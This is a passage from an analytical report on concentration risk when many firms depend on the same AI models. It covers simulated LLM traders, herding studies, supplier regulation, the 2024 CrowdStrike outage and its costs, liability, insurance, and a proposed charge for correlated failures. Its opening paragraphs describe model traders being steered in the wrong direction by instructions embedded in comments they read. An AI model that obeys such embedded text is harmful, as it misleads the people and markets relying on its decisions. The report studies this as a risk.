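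Sonnet, the strongest model, did worst on both measures. With accurate information, it did worst because it was more cautious, placing smaller orders than Gemini for the same gap between price and value. When misled, it traded in the wrong direction more often than not. One possible reason is that more capable models follow instructions more faithfully, and the comments contained instructions. If so, the experiment shows the danger of text that manipulates every trader at once as much as the danger of models that make similar decisions.

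According to the paper, better models are riskier because capable models from different developers behave alike. The simulated markets did not test this explanation, because each contained copies of only one model. A market with several models would show whether variety reduces the error. The researchers expect variety to help little when all the traders read the same false information, because that information would push every model in the same direction.

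Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, found that language models herded less than many had feared. In 2025 they gave models a standard laboratory task in which traders have private information about an asset and can also see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their private information and were less inclined than people to copy other traders. They did herd when told to maximise profit in situations where copying others was the best strategy.

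The two studies are compatible because they concern different causes of herding. Hansen and Lee tested whether models imitate other traders. Models can also all sell at once without imitation, because they interpret the same news in the same way. In the misled markets, the traders acted together because they had read the same comments.

### A theory of feedback between predictions and prices

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimated how much AI could enlarge losses in a crisis. In their model, investors trade a single risky asset. Human investors each make their own errors about its value, while AI investors also share an error because their systems are alike. AI predictions then feed back into the asset's value, and developers retrain AI systems on prices that earlier predictions have already affected. The model multiplies losses in extreme events by

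M = 1 / (1 − r), where r = φρβ / λ

Here φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ measures how alike their signals are, β is the strength of the feedback and λ is how far a given order moves the price. If any of φ, ρ or β is zero, r is zero and losses are not amplified. Shared errors alone would make prices more volatile but would not multiply losses in a crisis.

Meng and Chen use holdings reported by American investment managers from 2013 to 2024 to estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives an M between 1.18 and 1.54, so losses in extreme events are 18% to 54% larger than they would be without the effect. Because r is in the denominator of M, each equal increase in r adds more to losses than the last. If r reached 0.7, losses would be more than three times as large as without the effect.

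The 18% to 54% range is much less certain than it looks. Meng and Chen infer AI adoption from how similar managers' holdings became, but managers can hold similar shares for other reasons. They acknowledge that their estimate of the feedback does not establish cause and effect. Their theory is also inconsistent. They write that AI makes markets shallower, meaning each order moves prices more, but in their equations λ falls as more investors use AI, so each order moves prices less.

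Meng and Chen offer a test that could separate shared errors from forced selling. If debt is forcing funds to sell, their returns should spread apart in a crisis because they have different amounts of debt, whereas returns should stay about as similar as before if the funds are all making the same AI error. In crises, the spread of returns rose by 8% among managers they classify as AI users, an increase that could be chance, and by 41% among other managers. The data are quarterly and include few crises, so this is suggestive at best.

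In their model, herding might also be hard to reverse because people's own judgement deteriorates as they rely on AI. Going back to human decisions then becomes less attractive, even after the danger is obvious. A firm that keeps its analysts in practice would have a better backup than one that only keeps a second AI model.

### Rules for shared suppliers

Financial regulators once had little power over technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places duties on both financial firms and their technology suppliers. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. Before using a supplier for an important function, they must consider whether it would be hard to replace, and they must plan how they would stop using it.

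DORA also lets European authorities designate a supplier as critical and supervise it directly. They can demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort national regulators can tell financial firms to stop using the supplier.

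The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank therefore buys Claude from a supervised company if it goes through Amazon, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic. Google develops foundation models and sells them through its cloud business, so it comes closest to being a designated model developer. Supervising Amazon's data centres would not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026.

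Britain's critical third parties regime gives regulators similar oversight of suppliers whose failure could affect several financial firms, as Raconteur explains. The Treasury designates the suppliers, which must then map the resources behind their services, test how they would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any. The Bank of England has said that AI model suppliers could become critical third parties as financial firms use AI models more.

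The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance of June 2026 also covers concentrated supply chains. But the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the Board did not intend the guidance to set an international standard or design it for the risks of the most advanced models.

None of these rules limits a supplier's share. Geer and colleagues proposed a 50% cap in 2003, but it would have little effect on British finance as the 2024 survey measured it, since the top three model suppliers together had less than half. The cap might matter if share were measured differently. Most respondents to the Cambridge survey used OpenAI, but many also used other developers, so a regulator would have to decide whether to measure share by customers, spending or the importance of the work.

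A cap on suppliers would also do little about herding if rival models respond to news in similar ways. Limiting leverage would help regardless of which models the funds used. The BIS proposes minimum "haircuts" on loans secured with bonds, which would require funds to pay at least a set share of each purchase with their own money. If the 40 funds in the fire sale had paid for 20% of their bonds themselves instead of 10%, the price would have fallen by 3.9% instead of 9.7%.

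## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and who pays for shared failures

Financial regulators' rules for shared suppliers mostly concern preparing for a failure and do not settle who pays for one. The best evidence on who pays comes from 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved, but airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency telephone lines lost service that day. Two years of lawsuits and company accounts show fairly clearly who bore the costs.

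### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe other programs. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer. Between releases of Falcon, CrowdStrike sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one of these files caused the crash.

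1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition listed 21 pieces of information for Falcon to compare, but the program supplied only 20.
2. For months this did no harm, because every file told Falcon to accept anything as the 21st piece, so Falcon never looked for it.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent a file that required something specific in the 21st place. A checking tool approved the file, because the tool also assumed that Falcon would have 21 pieces.
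4. On each computer, Falcon looked for the 21st piece, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's checking tool contained the same wrong assumption as the definition it was meant to check. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o failed for a similar reason, because they relied on the same user ratings as the training.

CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the computers first and paused long enough to notice the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. Delta Air Lines alleges that it had already declined automatic updates and got the file anyway, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If so, declining automatic updates, which protected many LiteLLM users in March 2026, did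 not protect Delta.

CrowdStrike had about 20% of the cybersecurity market, according to the reinsurance broker Acrisure Re, cited by S&P Global. That was far below Microsoft's market share in 2003, and a 50% cap like the one Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems would not have applied to CrowdStrike. Microsoft estimated that the update hit under 1% of Windows computers. The outage was serious because CrowdStrike's customers included half of the Fortune 500, and many of its customers provide services that people cannot easily do without.

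CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not start properly and so could not download the correction. Staff had to reset them, often by hand. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that 97% of the affected machines were working again by 24 July, though some companies took weeks to recover fully. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers CrowdStrike could see online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

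Spare computers were no help if they also ran Windows and Falcon. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. A company that ran the same service on both Windows and Linux would therefore have had a backup.

### What the outage cost

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, estimated that the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses, and that 125 of the companies had losses, averaging $44 million each.

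The losses fell unevenly. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion and banks lost $1.15 billion. Those two sectors bore 57% of the total loss but earn only 20% of the Fortune 500's revenue. All six Fortune 500 airlines lost money, about $860 million in total, while the 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million.

Parametrix published these figures five days after the outage, when Delta was still recovering. It also sells outage insurance, so it benefits when outages look expensive. Delta later said it lost about $500 million, and United Airlines said it lost $113.6 million. Together these losses make up 71% of Parametrix's estimate for the six airlines, which is plausible given that Delta was the worst hit. The full cost of the outage was higher than $5.4 billion because that figure excludes smaller companies, public services, foreign firms and stranded passengers.

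Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies agree to bear the first part of any loss and buy little cover relative to the cost of a long outage. The modelling company CyberCube estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which could still have been the worst loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, according to CIO Dive.

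United was well insured by comparison. The airline news service ch-aviation reports that United had up to $200 million of cover above the first $50 million of losses. United lost $113.6 million, so it could claim at most $63.6 million, or 56% of its loss. Seven of its eight insurers paid. The eighth, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share, arguing that some of United's payments to passengers were voluntary and that United had already recovered part of its losses from others. United sued Homesite in July 2026.

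### Who paid

CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to bear most of the loss from such an outage. The company's standard terms exclude liability for lost profits and revenue, and limit other damages to the total fees for the product over the customer's subscription. If a product doesn't work properly, customers are entitled to a repair or a refund for the unused part of the subscription.

Delta, the main customer trying to recover more, sued in a Georgia court in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyer had already argued that the company's liability should be below $10 million (Fortune, 2024), less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss. In May 2025 the judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, the second because CrowdStrike had allegedly installed the file without permission. The gross negligence claim matters because many American courts will not enforce a limit on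 liability against a party that was grossly negligent. However, the judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond those in the contract. Two years after the outage, the case had not reached trial. In its accounts for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Passengers have recovered nothing from CrowdStrike. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their lawsuit in June 2025 because a federal airline deregulation law overrides such state-law claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

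CrowdStrike's shareholders also lost their lawsuit. They argued that the company had misled them about its testing, but Pitman ruled in January 2026 that they had not shown any intent to defraud, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The shareholders did not appeal.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists expenses from the outage of $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the following year. The company had another $18 million in expenses by April 2026. The total of $196 million, after insurance, is 3.6% of Parametrix's estimate of the Fortune 500's losses, and much of it probably went to lawyers and consultants. CrowdStrike offered settlements to some customers, but called the amounts immaterial and expected its insurers to cover them entirely.

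CrowdStrike also offered customers what it called commitment packages, which included discounts and extra products, according to the software data company Latka. These packages reduced later sales, so they do not appear among the expenses. Latka reports that net retention, which compares what existing customers spend with what they spent a year earlier, fell from 119% to 112% in the year to January 2025. The outage may not have caused the whole fall, but if it did, it cost CrowdStrike about seven cents for every dollar those customers had spent a year earlier.

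Few customers left CrowdStrike. In the first full quarter after the outage, its gross retention, the share of existing business that customers renewed, fell by less than half a percentage point and stayed above 97%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In November 2026 the company reported $419 million of new annual recurring revenue in what its chief executive called the best quarter in its history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

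The share price reacted more strongly at first, falling 32% in 11 days. That removed $25 billion of market value, which implies that the company had been worth about $78 billion. By November 2026 it was worth about $235 billion, three times its value before the fall. The fall was nearly five times as large as the Fortune 500's estimated losses, so investors briefly expected far worse consequences for CrowdStrike than it has suffered. The $25 billion is better evidence of what executives feared in July 2024 than of what the outage cost the company.

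### Putting a price on the 1,000 firms

The earlier example of 1,000 firms counted failures but not their cost. Suppose each firm that stops loses $1 million, and k simultaneous failures add a further $2,000 × k² in losses because help and substitutes run short. One failure then adds only $2,000, but 100 add $20 million and 1,000 add $2 billion.

If one model serves all the firms, its failure costs $3 billion, made up of $1 billion in the firms' own losses and $2 billion in extra losses. With a 1% chance of failure per year, the expected loss is $30 million a year. With ten models, the expected extra loss is $2,000 times the average of k², where k is the number of firms hit by a failure in a year. The average of k² is the variance of k plus the square of its mean. If the models fail independently, the variance is 990 and the mean is 10, so the average of k² is 1,090 and the expected extra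 loss is $2.18 million a year.

| | Firms' own losses | Extra loss from failing together | Expected yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $10m | $20m | $30m |
| Ten models, failures independent | $10m | $2.2m | $12.2m |
| Ten models, correlation 0.5 | $10m | $11.1m | $21.1m |

Spreading the firms over ten models cuts the extra loss by nearly 90% if the models fail independently, but by less than half if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. The dollar figures are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on how fast the extra loss grows.

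Suppose that the sole developer refunds each customer a year's fee of $50,000 after a failure. It pays $50 million, which is 1.7% of the $3 billion loss and close to the 2% that Delta would recover if CrowdStrike's lawyer is right. The refund gives the developer little reason to prevent failures. Halving the chance of a failure would save society $15 million a year, but it would save the developer only $250,000 a year in refunds. A precaution that did this for $10 million a year would be worth buying for society, but the developer would not buy it.

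The remaining 98.3% falls on the customers and on people who depend on them. Like the employers who share a hiring algorithm, customers ignore most of it when they choose a model.

### Whether a developer counts the cost

Foundation model developers sell on terms similar to CrowdStrike's. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 excluded lost profits and generally limited damages to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. A limit based on fees protects customers less as models get cheaper, because a firm that pays half as much for the same work could recover only half as much after an equally costly failure. People who download open-weight models often pay the publisher nothing.

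A developer loses customers as well as paying refunds, so the claim that no developer prices the risk is too strong. If a tenth of the 1,000 firms left after a failure, and each would otherwise have stayed for five more years, the developer would lose $25 million in revenue. With refunds, the total cost to the developer would be $75 million, or 2.5% of the loss. If half left, it would be $175 million, or 5.8%.

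The threat of losing customers may be stronger for AI developers than it was for CrowdStrike, whose product is hard to replace on thousands of machines. Many of Fable 5's users switched models in minutes, though customers who had built products around it would have taken longer.

The threat of losing customers also deters a developer much more from failing alone than from failing together with its rivals. If one developer's model fails alone, its customers can move to a rival, but if all the leading models make the same error in the same week, no rival looks better and each developer can point out that the others failed too. Keynes similarly observed in 1931 that a banker who is ruined in the same conventional way as everyone else escapes blame.

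### Guarding one basket

Depending on a few well-protected foundation models has some merit, because a developer with many customers can spread the cost of security over all of them.

Suppose that a precaution costs each developer $100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%. The sole developer would owe $50 million in refunds after a failure, so it expects to save $250,000 a year and buys the precaution. Ten developers with 100 customers each would owe only $5 million apiece, so each would expect to save $25,000 a year and would not buy it.

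The expected yearly loss with the sole developer is then $15 million, compared with $12.2 million for ten independent developers without the precaution and $21.1 million for ten whose failures have a correlation of 0.5. One model has a lower expected loss than ten independent ones only if its chance of failure is below 0.41%, and than the ten correlated ones only if it is below 0.70%. Whether a well-guarded monopoly is safer than competition can therefore depend on how alike the rival models are. The monopoly still has a 1 in 200 chance each year of the full $3 billion loss, which the average does not show.

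Large suppliers do not always protect their systems well. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services had a 15-hour outage. A month later, the internet company Cloudflare had its worst outage in six years after a small change made a configuration file larger than its system expected, a fault similar to CrowdStrike's. All three companies had a lot of business to lose and the money to spend on testing.

A dominant developer also has more reason than a small one to consider the extra loss from simultaneous failures. If two developers with 100 customers each fail on the same day, the extra loss is $80 million, compared with $40 million if they fail separately. Half of the additional $40 million falls on each developer's customers, so a developer that had to compensate its own customers in full would still ignore the $20 million that its failure added to the losses of the other's customers. A sole developer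 under the same rule would take the entire extra loss into account.

A fixed refund removes this advantage. The sole developer pays 1.7% of the loss it causes, while a developer with 100 customers pays $5 million of a $120 million loss, or 4.2%, when it fails alone. Being large gives a developer a reason to consider the clustered loss only if its payments grow with that loss.

### A correlation that nobody controls

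A developer can reduce its own chance of failure by testing more, but the correlation between two developers' failures depends on both of them. It also depends on things each developer cannot see, such as the other's unpublished test results or whether both buy training examples from the same contractor.

In the example with ten models and a correlation of 0.5, if one developer made its failures independent of the other nine's, the expected loss would fall by about $1.8 million a year. Half of that benefit would go to the developer's own customers, who would be less likely to lose service when everyone else does, and half to its rivals' customers. The developer cannot charge its rivals' customers for their half, and would find it hard to prove the benefit to its own customers.

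Developers sometimes differ for ordinary commercial reasons, such as owning different data or specialising in different work. Any resulting reduction in shared failures is a side effect, and it can disappear when a rival copies a method that works.

### Liability

Removing the limits on damages, as Geer and colleagues wanted for software in 2003, is one way to make developers consider the full cost of a failure. If the sole developer had to pay for the whole $3 billion loss, its expected bill would be $30 million a year, and it would buy the $10 million precaution because that would save it $15 million.

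But no company can pay more than it has. If the developer's assets are worth $600 million, its expected bill is $6 million a year, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $600 million. The precaution would save it only $3 million, so the developer would not buy it. It would behave the same way whether the possible loss were $3 billion or $30 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the rare, very large failures that matter most for systemic risk.

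CrowdStrike could have paid for the Fortune 500's losses, since even at the low point of its share price it was worth about $53 billion, roughly ten times those losses. The largest AI developers could also pay for an outage of that size, but small developers and small companies that publish open-weight models could not. If full liability drove these smaller companies out of the market, customers would have fewer models to choose from.

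Liability is also poorly suited to errors that rival models share. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and following normal industry practice is evidence that it did. If five models misread a new tax rule in the same way, each developer can cite the others' mistakes as evidence that the error was hard to avoid. Courts would then be most lenient about the failures that affect the most people at once. Making developers pay regardless of fault would avoid this, but they would also have to pay for errors that nobody could have prevented.

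People without a contract face a further obstacle, as the airline passengers found. Even if Delta's claim succeeded, the passengers would get nothing beyond what Delta had already paid them.

### Insurance

Insurance works well when claims are independent. An insurer covering 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of a $3 million loss in a given year would expect ten claims a year, and would face more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If the firms all depend on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $3 billion about one year in 100. If keeping that much money available at short notice costs 5% a year, the insurer spends $150 million a year, five times the expected loss. The premium would have to be about $180,000 per firm instead of $30,000, and most firms would not pay it. Parametrix advises insurers to spread their cover over different industries,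 company sizes and suppliers, but rival AI developers may not be different enough for this to help much.

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI for this reason. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. By contrast, in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Insurers could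 encourage clients to diversify by charging more to those that use the most common models, but an exclusion doesn't do this because the premium is the same whichever model a client uses.

### A charge for adding to joint loss

A government could charge for the risk directly. When k firms are down together, the extra loss in the example is $2,000 × k², and one more failure raises it by about $4,000 × k. The additional firm bears about half of that itself, and the other half falls on the rest. A charge on each customer of model i, equal to the average harm its choice does to others, would therefore be

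$2,000 × [n₁P(i,1) + n₂P(i,2) + …]

Here n₁ is the number of firms using model 1, and P(i,1) is the chance that model i and model 1 both fail in a given year. For model i's own customers, this is the chance that model i fails. If every firm uses the same model, the charge is $20,000 a year per firm. It falls to $2,180 with ten independent models, and to $11,090 with ten models whose failures have a correlation of 0.5. Customers could reduce the charge by choosing a model that fails at different times from the popular ones, and developers could reduce it by building one.

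A charge based on market share would be much simpler, but it could push customers toward models that fail together. Suppose models A and B each have 300 customers and always fail together, perhaps because they share a base model. Model C has 400 customers and fails independently. Each model has a 1% chance of failure.

| Model | Market share | Charge per customer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $12,080 |
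| B | 30% | $12,080 |
| C | 40% | $8,120 |

Model C has the largest share but adds the least to joint loss. A charge on market share would fall most heavily on C's customers and encourage them to move to A or B, which would make a joint failure larger. Belgaid reaches the same conclusion about fertiliser advice, where the Herfindahl–Hirschman index tracks losses from shared errors only if the models are equally accurate and their common errors are independent.

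The best mix of models can also be very uneven. In Belgaid's calculations, the mix that reduced total loss the most, without lowering farms' accuracy too much, still left 91% of barley farms on the most accurate model. For silage maize, where the second-best model was nearly as good, the share was 57%. A charge can allow for this because customers who gain enough from the best model will pay it and stay, whereas a cap on market share would force some customers to move regardless of how much they lost.

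The numbers for the formula are hard to find. If the extra loss grows with the square of k, a regulator needs only the chance that each pair of models fails together. If it grows faster, the regulator also needs the chance that three or more fail together, and Chen's tests suggest that relying on pairs would understate how often every model fails. Even for pairs, existing tests measure wrong answers to exam questions. The charge should also reflect outages, faulty updates and government orders, which are too rare to estimate from experience.

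A regulator could start by collecting information about common causes, such as which base model a product uses, which cloud company hosts it and which government could withdraw it. This would be enough to put A and B in the same group, though not to set an exact charge. The authorities that already supervise shared suppliers in finance could request this information before joint loss has been fully measured.
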